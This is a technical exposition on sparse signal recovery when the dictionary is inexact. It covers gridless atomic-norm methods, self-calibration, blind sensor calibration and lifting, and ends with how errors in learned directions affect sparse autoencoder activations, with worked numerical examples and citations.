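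The two tones at 9.25 and 9.75 bins, which gridded basis pursuit spread over all 64 atoms, start in phase and so count as positive. Minimising the atomic norm separates them exactly if there is no noise. (Their dual polynomial is the useless one that equals 1 everywhere, so the frequencies have to come from the Toeplitz matrix.)

This works only when there is little noise. Between two positive tones half a bin apart, no allowed polynomial dips more than about 1.5 per cent below 1. A false tone between them therefore adds almost nothing to the total weight, and a little noise can make it part of the solution.

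### Noise

With noisy samples, one minimises the atomic norm subject to a misfit of at most η, as in basis pursuit. Exact recovery is no longer possible, because a small shift in the frequencies can change the data by less than the noise.

The certificate shows how far they can shift. Both the true signal and the solution lie within η of the data, so they differ by at most 2η on the observed samples. Since |Q| never exceeds 1, the length of q is at most 1. Repeating the earlier argument with these two facts gives

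Σ |ĉ_l| (1 − |Q(f̂_l)|) ≤ 2η,

where ĉ_l and f̂_l are the estimated coefficients and frequencies. Near a true frequency, 1 − |Q| grows with the square of the distance. A strong coefficient must therefore be close to a true tone, and quartering the noise halves the distance this bound allows. A weak coefficient can be anywhere.

In *Support detection in super-resolution* (2013), Fernandez-Granda studies the spike positions directly, using a second polynomial that equals 1 at one spike and 0 at all the others. Candès and Fernandez-Granda instead measure the error in the recovered signal. They place the spikes on a grid of N points, finer than the n samples would normally resolve, and call N/n the super-resolution factor. The error is at most a constant times the noise times the square of this factor, so doubling the resolution quadruples the bound. *Super-Resolution from Noisy Data* (2012)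 extends the result to spikes at arbitrary positions. Both results require the separation of 2/f_c.

The noise guarantees don't rule out false activations. *Enhancing Sparsity and Resolution via Reweighted Atomic Norm Minimization* (Yang and Xie, 2014) tested the plain atomic norm on four sources received by ten antennas, with two of the sources only 0.2 bins apart. In 100 noisy runs, it never separated the two close sources when the sources were uncorrelated, and it always returned many spurious sources.

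### Comparison with gridded recovery

*Compressed Sensing off the Grid* compares the semidefinite program with basis pursuit on grids 4, 16 and 64 times finer than the Fourier grid. Each of the 1,920 test signals had 64, 128 or 256 samples, and the methods received a random, noiseless subset of those samples. The table gives medians.

| Method | Error in the recovered signal | Running time |
|---|---|---|
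| Atomic norm | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 34 s |
| Basis pursuit, F = 4 | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 12 s |
| Basis pursuit, F = 16 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 20 s |
| Basis pursuit, F = 64 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 70 s |

The gridless method is far more accurate than basis pursuit on the finest grid and takes half the time. The timings are from 2013, so the relative times are more informative than the absolute ones.

Each fourfold refinement of the grid cuts the gridded error by a factor of 16, the square of the refinement. This fits with two neighbouring atoms combining to approximate a tone, which leaves an error of second order in the grid spacing. It also suggests that the gridless method's advantage depends on clean data, since errors of 0.08 per cent and 10⁻⁹ would be hard to tell apart with 1 per cent noise in the samples.

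The table shows the error in the signal, not in the frequencies. In a separate example with 256 time points, 40 samples and six tones, the gridless method also located the frequencies most accurately, and basis pursuit came closer to that accuracy as its grid became finer.

### The cost of the semidefinite program

The program's main variable is a matrix with n + 1 rows and columns, so a record of 10,000 samples would need 100 million entries. First-order methods such as ADMM need less computation per step, but each step still requires the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix of about this size. In Yang and Xie's antenna example, ADMM reduced the average time from 0.87 to 0.20 seconds. However, ADMM converges slowly to high precision, and *Compressed Sensing off the Grid* reports that first-order methods could not locate the frequencies precisely enough.

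Radar needs two parameters for each echo, delay and frequency shift. Carathéodory's lemma doesn't extend to two dimensions, so replacing the Toeplitz matrix with its two-dimensional counterpart doesn't give the atomic norm in general. In *Precise Semidefinite Programming Formulation of Atomic Norm Minimization*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2013) instead work with the dual problem. They write the condition |Q| ≤ 1 in terms of sums of squares of polynomials, which again gives a semidefinite program. The user may have to increase the degree of these polynomials. To check a given degree, one extracts the frequencies, fits the coefficients and compares the sum of their absolute values with the dual optimum. If the two agree, the degree was high enough.

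Their example recovers eight pairs of frequencies from 60 samples of a 12 × 12 array. The lowest degree is enough, but even this small array needs a matrix with 144 rows. A 100 × 100 array would need one with at least 10,000 rows.

Prior knowledge can make recovery easier, although it doesn't shrink the matrix. A radar engineer may know roughly how fast an aircraft flies, and therefore which frequency bands can contain its echo. In *Super-resolution Line Spectrum Estimation with Block Priors*, Mishra, Cho and colleagues (2014) exclude every competing solution with a tone outside such bands, so the certificate has to satisfy |Q| ≤ 1 only inside them.

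### Reweighting to resolve closer tones

The number of tones is the rank of the Toeplitz matrix, that is, its number of nonzero eigenvalues. Minimising this number directly has no resolution limit but is intractable. The atomic norm replaces it with the sum of the eigenvalues, and this relaxation is why the tones must be separated. Yang and Xie instead minimise the sum of ln(λ_k + ε) over the eigenvalues λ_k, which behaves like the atomic norm for large ε and like the number of tones as ε approaches zero.

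The logarithm makes the problem non-convex, so they solve it in rounds:

1. Minimise the ordinary atomic norm.
2. Make frequencies near the current estimates cheaper and all others more expensive.
3. Minimise the weighted atomic norm, which is again a semidefinite program.
4. Halve ε and return to step 2 until the solution settles.

One noiseless example used 30 of 64 samples of a signal with five tones. The first three tones were only 0.51 and 1.09 bins apart. The ordinary atomic norm found the region containing these three, but not their number or positions. The second round isolated the third tone, and the third round separated the first two. Each round took about 1.7 seconds.

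The method is guaranteed to converge only to a local minimum, and Yang and Xie don't prove that it recovers the true tones. Their evidence that it does is empirical but fairly strong. When five signals shared the same frequencies, they found no failures with up to 20 tones and gaps as small as 0.3 bins, again without noise.

In the noisy test with ten antennas, the reweighted method always returned four sources near the true positions, though the estimates for the two close ones tended to merge. *A mathematical theory of super resolution and two point resolution* makes a relevant distinction between finding the number of sources and locating them stably, two tasks that need different separations between the sources.

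### Adding and moving atoms

The semidefinite program depends on the algebra of tones, and there is often no such program for other continuous families, such as pulses of a known shape at unknown times. Conditional gradient methods need only a way to evaluate an atom and its derivative at any parameter value.

1. Compute the residual of the current fit.
2. Search the whole parameter range for the atom with the largest absolute inner product with the residual, and add it.
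3. Refit all the coefficients, subject to a limit on their sum of absolute values, and drop any that become zero.
4. Move the parameters of all the chosen atoms by gradient descent to reduce the misfit, then return to step 1.

The second step follows from the geometry of the atomic norm. Among all signals whose atomic norm is within the limit, the one that most reduces the misfit, to first order, is always a multiple of a single atom. The method therefore stores a short list of atoms instead of an n × n matrix.

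Without the fourth step, this would resemble OMP with an infinite dictionary. For two equal tones 1.5 bins apart and in phase at the middle of the record, the first search picks a frequency about 0.09 bins outside the nearer tone, because the other tone's side lobe pushes the peak outward. OMP would keep that error and add more atoms to compensate for it. Once the second tone is in the list, descent on both frequencies can bring them to their true values.

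The search in the second step is not convex. With one or two parameters, a coarse grid followed by local refinement usually finds the maximum, and the grid does not limit the final precision because it only supplies the starting point. With many parameters, the search can become the bottleneck. Moving the atoms is also non-convex, but a bad move does limited damage as long as the search and the refit still work.

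Continuous basis pursuit keeps the grid but lets each atom vary between grid points. As the parameter moves half a grid step either way, the atom traces a short curve. The method gives each grid point a small group of vectors whose combinations can approximate this curve, and constrains the coefficients to keep the combination close to it. The simplest group is the atom and its derivative, which gives a first-order Taylor approximation with an error that shrinks with the square of the grid spacing. A circular arc through three points on the curve is more accurate, with an error that shrinks with the cube of the spacing. Using the nearest atom alone gives an error that shrinks only with the first power.

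For positive amplitudes, the constraints in continuous basis pursuit are convex, so the solver reaches the global optimum, but the problem has two or three times as many unknowns on the same grid. The method reduces the discretisation error, but close components remain hard to separate because the groups at neighbouring grid points are still similar.

### When the atoms have the wrong form

All these methods remove the error that comes from the grid, but they still assume that the formula for the atoms is correct. If the true atom isn't in the continuous family, E is nonzero again, and no finer grid or better frequency would reduce it.

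Suppose that the dictionary contains every pure tone, but the true tone decays to 37 per cent of its initial strength by the end of the record. Its cosine similarity with the nearest pure tone is 0.96, which leaves a residual whose norm is 28 per cent of the signal's. For a chirp, whose frequency changes over time, a rise of two bins over the record gives a cosine similarity of 0.89 and a residual of 45 per cent. A gridless method that has to reproduce the data closely will fit this residual with extra tones, whose frequencies are precisely estimated but don't correspond to real components of the signal.

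Kusano, Yatabe and Oikawa (2021) encountered this problem in *Sparse Time-Frequency Representation via Atomic Norm Minimization* with a signal made of a steady tone and two chirps. They cut the signal into short overlapping windows and first coded each window separately with gridless tones. The steady tone got a sparse code, whereas basis pursuit on a grid of 1,024 frequencies needed several coefficients for it in every window. The chirps did not, because they aren't tones within a window.

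Kusano and colleagues improved the result by requiring only that the overlapping windows add up to the whole signal, so no window had to match its piece exactly. This gave the sparsest of the five representations they compared, although the atoms were still pure tones.

In imaging, the corresponding assumption is that the blur is known. Fernandez-Granda's guarantee holds for any instrument, provided its low-frequency response is known. If the assumed response is wrong, every spike has the wrong shape in the model, wherever the method places it. Unknown sensor gains likewise give every tone the wrong shape.

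## When can the dictionary error be estimated along with the code?

An engineer who doesn't know the sensor gains or the exact frequencies of the tones can try to estimate them along with the code, from the same data. Signal processing researchers call this self-calibration.

A single signal can't determine an arbitrary dictionary error. Take any nonzero code x, however wrong. The error

E = (D̂x − y)xᵀ/‖x‖₂²

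gives (D̂ − E)x = y, so this code fits the signal perfectly. In the earlier example with 65,536 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, E has 268 million entries, while a signal supplies 4,096 numbers.

Choosing the smallest dictionary error that fits the signal can still give the wrong code. For the signal 3s₁ and the tilted spike (0.98, 0.199, 0, 0), the true code requires an error of length 0.2, while the exact basis pursuit code, with 2.54 on the tilted spike and 0.51 on each of w₃ and w₄, requires none.

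The missing information can come from the form of the error or from more signals. If a few numbers describe E, one signal may be enough. If many signals share the same E, they can determine it together because their codes vary while E stays the same. More signals didn't reduce the bias earlier because the dictionary was held fixed, but they help when E is estimated too.

### Penalising the size of the error

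Zhu, Leus and Giannakis (2010), in *Sparsity-Cognizant Total Least-Squares for Perturbed Compressive Sampling*, assume only that the entries of E are small. Their method, sparse total least squares, minimises

‖y − (D̂ − E)x‖₂² + ‖E‖_F² + λ‖x‖₁

over both x and E, where ‖E‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of E. For a fixed x, the best E has a closed form, and substituting it leaves a problem in x alone:

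‖y − D̂x‖₂²/(1 + ‖x‖₂²) + λ‖x‖₁.

The denominator is the variance of the total noise in each entry of the signal when the entries of E and e all have variance 1. A code with larger coefficients may therefore leave a larger misfit, much as in the MU selector. Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimate is the most probable one if the errors are Gaussian with equal variances and the coefficients follow a Laplace distribution. If the variances differ, the terms need different weights.

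The problem is not convex, but the following two steps never increase the cost.

1. Hold E fixed and solve a Lasso problem with the dictionary D̂ − E.
2. Hold x fixed, set E = (D̂x − y)xᵀ/(1 + ‖x‖₂²), and return to step 1.

For the signal 3s₁, the smallest penalty that removes every false activation leaves a coefficient of 2.59 on the tilted spike, compared with 2.36 for the Lasso. The corrected atom is 1.3 degrees from s₁ instead of 11.5, but it is 14 per cent too long. Rescaling it to length one raises the coefficient to 2.94. The data determine only the product of an atom and its coefficient, so a method that estimates both must fix the scale of one of them.

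When several atoms are active, step 2 moves each one along the residual, as perturbed OMP does, but by an amount proportional to its coefficient. In the earlier example with 64 active atoms at a cosine similarity of 0.9, one update starting from the least-squares code raises the cosine only to 0.902, which is no better than perturbed OMP.

The two steps are guaranteed to reach a stationary point, which may be a poor local minimum. Zhu and colleagues compared them with a much slower search that approaches the global minimum. The objective values were similar, but the test had only six measurements, ten atoms and two active coefficients.

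In a larger test with 20 measurements and 40 atoms, five of them active, sparse total least squares found the support more accurately than the Lasso over a range of moderate penalties. Its coefficient errors were only slightly smaller than the Lasso's, and they were larger under heavy penalties. This modest gain is roughly what one would expect when E is known only to be small.

### Errors with known directions

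Much more is possible if we know the direction in which each atom is wrong. *Robustly Stable Signal Recovery in Compressed Sensing with Structured Matrix Perturbation*, by Yang, Zhang and Xie, uses the model

y = (D̂ + BΔ)x + e,

where column b_j of B is the known direction of atom j's error, with length one, and Δ is a diagonal matrix of unknown sizes β_j, none larger than r in absolute value. Writing p_j = β_jx_j turns this into

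y = D̂x + Bp + e,

which is linear in x and p. The two vectors have the same support, so K active atoms bring 2K unknown numbers, however large the dictionary is. The size β_j has no effect on the signal if atom j is inactive, so only the sizes for active atoms can be recovered.

The method minimises ‖x‖₁ over all codes and allowed sizes that leave a misfit no larger than the additive noise. The tolerance doesn't have to allow for Ex, because the true code and sizes together fit the signal up to e.

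Let δ̄ be the restricted isometry constant of the combined matrix [D̂, B], counting only vectors that use up to 2K atoms and the error directions of those same atoms. *Robustly Stable Signal Recovery in Compressed Sensing with Structured Matrix Perturbation* proves that if the code is K-sparse and

δ̄ < 1/(1 + √(2(1 + r²))),

the code error is at most a constant times the additive noise. For δ̄ = 0.2, the constant is 8.5 when r = 0.1 and 11.0 when r = 1, where the error may be as long as the atom itself. Herman and Strohmer's theorem for an unstructured error stops at a relative error of 0.19. (For codes that are only approximately sparse, the bound has an extra term that grows with r, so the guarantee needs small errors there.)

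The condition on δ̄ rules out error directions that point toward other atoms. Take the signal 3s₁ + s₂ with the spike tilted toward s₂, and suppose we know the tilt's direction and that its size is at most 0.2. That direction is almost parallel to s₂, so tilting the spike further has nearly the same effect as adding s₂. Minimising ‖x‖₁ then fits the signal perfectly with a coefficient of 3.10 on the tilted spike and zero on s₂.

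The main application is to tones whose frequencies fall between grid points. The known direction is then the atom's derivative with respect to frequency, as in the first-order version of continuous basis pursuit, and β_j is the tone's offset from the grid point. The table shows how much of a tone this correction leaves unexplained at the largest possible offset, with time measured from the middle of the record.

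| Refinement factor F | Largest offset, in bins | Error of the nearest atom | Error after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

The theorem treats this remainder as noise. The correction therefore helps little on the standard grid but a lot on a slightly finer one.

### Solving for the code and the sizes

If all the coefficients are positive, the limit on β_j becomes −rx_j ≤ p_j ≤ rx_j and the whole problem is convex. Otherwise, Yang and colleagues alternate between running basis pursuit with the current atoms and adjusting the sizes to reduce the misfit.

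This alternation can get stuck in the first round. Suppose we know the direction of the tilted spike's error and the signal is 3s₁. With a tolerance of zero, the first basis pursuit step returns the false code on the tilted spike, w₃ and w₄. This code fits the signal perfectly, so the second step has no misfit to reduce and the atom never moves. With a tolerance of 0.3, the first round moves the atom about 40 per cent of the way. Later rounds move it the remaining distance, giving an estimated error size of 0.21 (the true size is 0.2) and a coefficient of 2.70.

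The error bound holds for any code and sizes within the tolerance, not just the best solution, provided ‖x‖₁ is no larger than for the true code. The alternating method met this requirement in every one of more than 3,700 simulated trials, though these were noisy and so had a positive tolerance.

In those simulations, with 200 atoms, ten active ones and r = 0.1, reducing the code error to 0.05 took about 55 measurements when the exact dictionary was known. The alternating method needed about 65. Treating x and p as one long sparse vector, without using their shared support, needed about 95. Basis pursuit with D̂ never reached an error of 0.05.

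They also tested the method with 30 sensors and two sources whose directions fell between the points of a 90-point grid. In 1,000 trials, every estimated direction was within half a grid step of the truth, and most were much closer. The theorem would have required at least 145 sensors, so the method worked well in a case its guarantee doesn't cover.

In *Joint Sparse Recovery Method for Compressed Sensing with Structured Dictionary Mismatches*, Tan, Yang and Nehorai (2013) make the problem convex for coefficients of any sign. They drop the limit on β_j and replace ‖x‖₁ with the sum of √(x_j² + p_j²), which encourages x_j and p_j to be zero together. For a K-sparse code, their error bound also depends only on the noise, but it requires a joint restricted isometry constant below 0.19.

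One then computes β_j as p_j/x_j, which is unreliable when x_j is small. Without the limit on β_j, this ratio can exceed half a grid step, or x_j can be zero while p_j is not, which corresponds to no possible frequency. Adding the limit back makes the problem non-convex again unless the coefficients are positive.

With noise, a source halfway between two grid points usually activates both, as it does on a fine grid. Tan and colleagues merge each such pair into one source at the weighted average position. This assumes that no two real sources are that close together.

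Nichols, Oh and Willett use the exact formula for a tone instead of the Taylor expansion. They alternate between a Lasso step and a search over the frequency of each active atom, one at a time. Each step is a convex problem if the grid is at least 1.5 times as fine as the Fourier grid and the true frequencies are at least one grid step apart. The objective then decreases steadily but may not reach the global minimum.

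Nichols and colleagues tested this method on signals with 256 samples, using 128 random measurements. The method placed the frequencies more accurately than the Lasso did on a finer fixed grid, where the Lasso tended to put several atoms around each tone. On randomly chosen samples, the method was nearly as accurate as atomic norm minimisation and much faster, since atomic norm minimisation took roughly two minutes. Sometimes two neighbouring atoms moved to the same frequency and split the tone's coefficient between them.

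### When the assumed form is wrong

All of these methods need the right directions for the dictionary error. For the chirp in the previous section, adding the derivative of the best pure tone doesn't reduce the 45 per cent residual at all, because the chirp departs from the tone symmetrically about the middle of the record, while the derivative has opposite signs in the two halves.

The decaying tone is more misleading. Its frequency was already right, but adding the derivative still cuts its residual from 28 to 3.5 per cent, which could be mistaken for a successful frequency correction. The ratio p_j/x_j shows that the model is wrong, because it is imaginary and a frequency offset would make it real. A method that requires β_j to be real would leave most of the residual in place.

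Zhu and colleagues show the benefit of modelling the dictionary error in the right form. In one test, a radio transmitter stood at the centre of four grid points. The Lasso returned four transmitters, one at each point. A structured version of total least squares modelled how the error in position changes the signal strength at each receiver. It returned one transmitter, and a finer search around it found the true position. The researchers didn't report a result for the unstructured version.

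### Unknown sensor gains

The error has a different structure when the dictionary D̂ is correct except that each sensor multiplies its reading by an unknown gain. The true dictionary is then GD̂, where G is a diagonal matrix with one gain per sensor. *Blind calibration for compressed sensing by convex optimization* (Gribonval, Chardon and Daudet, 2011) gives the example of microphones whose frequency responses need individual calibration.

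If the test signals are known, least squares can estimate the gains directly. Blind calibration uses unknown test signals and assumes only that they are sparse and varied. For L signals, collected as the columns of Y with codes X, the model is Y = GD̂X.

The scale is ambiguous here too. Doubling every gain and halving every coefficient gives the same data, so the method can recover only relative gains. After fixing the overall scale, m sensors have m − 1 unknown gains. L signals supply mL numbers and have KL active coefficients, so even with known supports one needs

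L(m − K) ≥ m − 1.

For K below half of m, two signals pass this test, but one signal fails it whenever K is more than 1.

A small example shows what the second signal adds. Four sensors record (1, 1.5, 1, 1), and the dictionary is again the exact spikes and waves. This recording is consistent with two explanations. The true code could be a coefficient of 2 on w₁, with a gain of 1.5 on the second sensor, or it could be 2 on w₁ and 0.5 on the spike s₂, with perfect sensors.

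The same sensors then record a second signal. If it is (1, −1.5, 1, −1), a gain of 1.5 on the second sensor explains both recordings with one atom each, w₁ for the first and w₃ for the second. If it is (1, −1, 1, −1), the second sensor has no gain error, and the spike in the first recording was part of the signal.

Gribonval and colleagues find such solutions with a convex problem. Multiplying GD̂X by unknown gains makes the original constraint bilinear, but dividing by the gains instead gives

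G⁻¹Y = D̂X,

which is linear in the inverse gains and the codes. They minimise the sum of absolute coefficients subject to this equation, with the inverse gains summing to m. Without that last condition, the best solution would be zero for everything. In the example, this problem returns the right explanation for either second recording.

With only the first recording, the method returns w₁ and a faulty sensor, whatever actually produced the recording. It can fit any single signal without zero entries using one active atom, because the gains can turn any such signal into any atom. Two signals can also lead to the wrong answer. If a spike of 0.5 had accompanied the first wave and a spike of −0.5 the second, the recordings would be identical to those from the faulty sensor. The test signals must therefore be varied as well as sparse.

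The simulations used dictionaries of 100 random atoms and no additive noise. The logarithm of each gain was Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Ignoring the gains barely affected basis pursuit for σ up to about 0.03. At σ = 0.1, which corresponds to gain errors of roughly 10 per cent, basis pursuit succeeded in far fewer settings, and by σ = 0.3 it failed in all of them.

With 21 test signals, blind calibration still worked at σ = 1, where a typical gain is wrong by a factor of 2.7. Calibration succeeded only when the number of signals was above a sharp threshold. With too few signals and σ at or below 0.01, it gave worse results than ignoring the gains, because estimating the extra unknowns reduced accuracy more than the small gain errors did.

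*Convex Optimization Approaches for Blind Sensor Calibration using Sparsity* (Bilen, Puy and colleagues, 2013) extends the approach to sensors that change a signal's phase as well as its amplitude. If one can measure the same unknown signal several times through different known matrices, the code doesn't need to be sparse. *Self-Calibration and Bilinear Inverse Problems via Linear Least Squares* (2016) shows that, in that case, the total number of measurements only has to slightly exceed the number of unknown gains and coefficients.

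### One signal and a few gain parameters

One signal can be enough if the gains depend on fewer unknowns. For example, if the gains vary smoothly across an array, we can model them as g = Pc, where g is the vector of gains, P is a known matrix and c has only q entries. In *Self-Calibration and Biconvex Compressive Sensing*, Ling and Strohmer (2015) solve this case by lifting, which replaces two unknown vectors with one larger unknown matrix.

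If P_i and D̂_i are the ith rows of P and D̂, written as columns, sensor i records

y_i = (P_iᵀc)(D̂_iᵀx) = P_iᵀ(cxᵀ)D̂_i.

The measurements are linear in the matrix Z = cxᵀ, whose entries are the products of the entries of c and x. Only qK of its qn entries are nonzero. Ling and Strohmer's method, SparseLift, finds the matrix that fits the measurements with the smallest sum of absolute values of its entries. The best rank-one approximation of that matrix then gives c and x, up to a scale factor.

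Lifting produces a convex problem that no longer requires Z to be such a product. It treats the qK nonzero entries of Z as separate unknowns, although q + K numbers determine them. According to *Parametric Bilinear Generalized Approximate Message Passing* (2015), the number of measurements SparseLift needs grows in proportion to qK, both in theory and in simulations. With five gain parameters and ten active atoms, qK is 50, whereas q + K is only 15.

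The four-sensor example is too small for SparseLift. Suppose the gains are a common level plus an extra amount on the second sensor, with c = (1, 0.5). The true Z then has entries of 2 and 1 for w₁, which sum to 3. The false explanation, with perfect sensors and a real spike, has entries of 2 and 0.5, which sum to 2.5. SparseLift ranks the false explanation above the true one because its sum is smaller.

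Non-convex algorithms can use the product structure. The same 2015 paper tested one based on message passing, which repeatedly updates probability estimates for c and x. On noiseless data with 128 measurements and 256 atoms, it succeeded for a much larger range of q and K than SparseLift. The number of measurements it needed appeared to grow with q + K, though its performance stayed well short of the counting limit. *Bilinear Recovery using Adaptive Vector-AMP* (2018) reports a similar advantage for a later algorithm of this kind. Both papers used random Gaussian dictionaries. Of these methods, only SparseLift has a proof of recovery.

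Lifting can also handle errors other than unknown gains. *Plug-in Estimation in High-Dimensional Linear Inverse Problems* (2018) applies it whenever the true dictionary is an unknown combination of a few known matrices, which covers many calibration errors. *Auto-Calibration and Biconvex Compressive Sensing with Applications to Parallel MRI* (2024) builds on SparseLift for magnetic resonance imaging, where several receiver coils record the same image, each with its own unknown sensitivity. For a learned dictionary, there is usually no short list of known matrices that describes the possible errors.

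### Many signals and an unrestricted error

If every atom can be wrong in any direction, estimating the error requires more signals. The problem is then dictionary learning, with D̂ as the first guess. Gribonval and colleagues describe blind calibration as a simplified case of dictionary learning, in which the unknowns are m gains instead of the mn entries of the dictionary.

The same counting argument gives a minimum number of signals. A dictionary of n unit-length atoms in m dimensions has n(m − 1) unknowns, so even with known supports, L signals can determine it only if

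L(m − K) ≥ n(m − 1).

This is 267 signals for the experiments of Pali and colleagues, which had 256 atoms, 128 dimensions and six active atoms. They used 20,000 new signals in every round of learning. Most of the difference comes from having to find the supports, which are treated as known in the count. The signals must also be varied enough to separate the atoms. If two atoms were always active together with coefficients in the same ratio, their individual directions could not be recovered from any number of signals.

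The alternation works as in sparse total least squares, but each atom's correction is computed from many residuals. An atom's error appears in the residual whenever that atom is active, while the errors from other atoms change from signal to signal and partly cancel if their coefficients have random signs. With 64 active atoms, using a single signal hardly improved the atoms because their errors couldn't be separated, but they can be separated using thousands of signals with different supports.

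Learning can still converge to the wrong dictionary, as it did when Pali and colleagues used OMP and started from random atoms. It succeeded when they started from atoms 60 degrees away from the true ones, so a dictionary too inaccurate to give reliable codes can be a good starting point for learning.

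## How does an error in a learned direction change a sparse autoencoder's activations?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns a dictionary and, at the same time, how to code signals with it. The signals are the activations of another network, usually a language model. An activation is the list of numbers, often a few thousand, that the model computes at one of its layers for each word or word fragment. Researchers hope that the learned atoms correspond to features the model represents, such as French text or legal language.

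For an activation y, the encoder computes the latents

z = ReLU(W(y − b_dec) + b_enc),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as D̂z + b_dec. The rows of W are the encoder directions, the unit-length columns of D̂ are the learned dictionary, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard training method of that time, which minimises the squared reconstruction error plus λ‖z‖₁ over a large set of activations. This is essentially the Lasso objective, except that one fixed encoder has to supply the codes for every activation.

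The method makes the contested assumption that activations are sparse sums of feature directions, y = Dx, with more features than dimensions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues warn that SAEs build in sparsity and linearity, so people may draw wrong conclusions from them if the assumption is false. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) argues that SAE training also treats neighbouring patches of an image as independent, an assumption that a vision model's activations clearly violate.

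Good test scores don't show that an SAE has learned the true directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, cite SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points but which scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. An angular error is defined only relative to a true direction, so the calculations below assume that one exists.

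### The input to one latent

Suppose that latent j is meant to detect feature j. If we leave out b_dec, its input is

Σ_i ⟨w_j, d_i⟩x_i + b_j,

where w_j is its encoder direction (not one of the waves in the small dictionary), b_j is its entry of b_enc, and the sum runs over all the true features. The term with i = j is the signal, and the other terms are interference. The bias b_j is typically negative and acts as a threshold, so the latent fires when signal plus interference exceeds −b_j.

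If w_j has length one and lies at an angle θ to d_j, the signal is x_j cos θ. With a threshold t and no interference, the latent activates only if x_j is above t/cos θ. A cosine of 0.9 raises this limit only 11 per cent above t. The error also changes the interference. If w_j is tilted directly toward another feature's direction, at right angles to d_j, that feature adds interference equal to sin θ times its strength, or 44 per cent of it when the cosine is 0.9.

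For example, a latent for French text might have a threshold of 0.5, and legal language might have a direction orthogonal to the one for French. The table gives the latent's input before the threshold for the exact encoder direction and for two directions that each have a cosine of 0.9 with it.

| French | Legal | Exact | Tilted toward legal | Tilted away from legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
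| 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.49 (missed) | 0.49 (missed) |
| 0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.57 (false) | −0.57 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.00 | 1.47 | 0.33 (missed) |

A French latent whose learned direction is tilted toward legal language can activate on an English contract. If the direction is tilted away from legal language instead, the latent can stay inactive on a French contract, even though the French feature is at full strength. Testing only on ordinary French text would reveal neither error, because the latent activates normally there in both cases.

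Raising the threshold to 0.57 would stop the false firing, but the latent would then miss any French text with a strength below 0.63.

### Interference from many features

When many features are active, interference causes errors even if the encoder directions are exact. The earlier example had 65,536 random atoms in 4,096 dimensions, with 64 active at a strength of 1. If each encoder direction equals its atom, the interference at any latent is a sum of 64 random inner products, each typically about 1/64 in size, so its standard deviation is about 0.125. The table gives the expected number of errors per activation.

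| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.625 |
|---|---|---|
| False firings, exact or randomly tilted directions | 2.1 | 0.02 |
| Missed firings, exact directions | 0.002 | 0.08 |
| Missed firings, cosine of 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.85 |

As with thresholding, random tilts lower the signal to 0.9 but do not change the size of the interference, so they add missed firings but no false ones. At the higher threshold, the encoder misses about one of the 64 active features in a typical activation. When the directions are exact, it misses about one feature in every twelve activations.

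An error that tilts a latent directly toward another feature causes many more false activations than a random tilt. At a threshold of 0.5, the latent fires falsely about 30 per cent of the time when that feature is active, compared with 0.003 per cent for a random tilt.

### Coding badly with the right dictionary

Errors that occur even when the learned directions are exact come from computing the code in one step, not from the dictionary. Machine learning researchers call the resulting loss the amortisation gap, because the encoder does the work of solving the coding problem once, during training, instead of for each input. The gap is measured against the best code for the same dictionary, so a better solver can close it.

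For the signal 3s₁ in the small dictionary, an encoder that uses the exact atoms as its directions gives an input of 3 to the latent for s₁ and 1.5 to the latent for each of the four waves. Any common threshold low enough to detect a coefficient of 1 therefore activates all four wave latents. Unlike OMP, a one-step encoder can't subtract 3s₁ before it tests the waves.

An encoder can sometimes remove the leak by using directions that differ from the atoms. Take two atoms in two dimensions, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder uses the atoms themselves as its directions, the signal d₁ gives the second latent an input of 0.6. If it uses (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) instead, each latent receives exactly its own coefficient, but with 25 per cent more noise. Each of these directions has a cosine of 0.8 with its atom, which is an angle of about 37 degrees. Because a correct encoder direction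 can differ this much from the feature it detects, the decoder columns are a better guide to dictionary error.

An encoder W can pass every feature to its own latent at full strength without interference only if the dictionary D has no more atoms than dimensions. With n atoms in m dimensions, the matrix WD has rank at most m. Full strength means the diagonal entries of WD are all 1, so they sum to n. The squared entries of a matrix with this rank and diagonal sum add up to at least n²/m. The diagonal accounts for n of that total, so the squared interference averages at least n/m − 1 per latent.

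In the small dictionary this minimum is 1, and using the atoms as encoder directions achieves it. In the example with 65,536 atoms, better encoder directions would hardly help, because the minimum corresponds to a typical inner product of 0.0151, compared with 0.0156 for the atoms themselves.

An encoder can do better when the features follow a pattern. If two features never occur together, interference between them causes little error, and training can leave it in place to reduce interference elsewhere. The encoder then depends on the combinations of features in its training data and may fail on new ones.

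The threshold also helps recover features. Shi and colleagues describe two features that share a single dimension. As the features become sparser, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

A threshold can't remove all the interference. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that no encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU recovers every sparse code when there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active together. If one did, latent 1 would output zero when only feature 2 is active, so feature 2's contribution to it couldn't be positive. When both are active, latent 1 would output exactly feature 1's coefficient, so feature 2's contribution would have to be zero. The same argument applies to every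 pair, so WD, the encoder matrix times the dictionary, would be diagonal with no zeros on its diagonal. Its rank would then be n, the number of features, but it can't exceed m, the number of dimensions.

This worst-case result holds if even one code is unrecoverable. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it doesn't conflict with earlier theorems showing that a one-step encoder close to the true dictionary finds the right support for most random codes.

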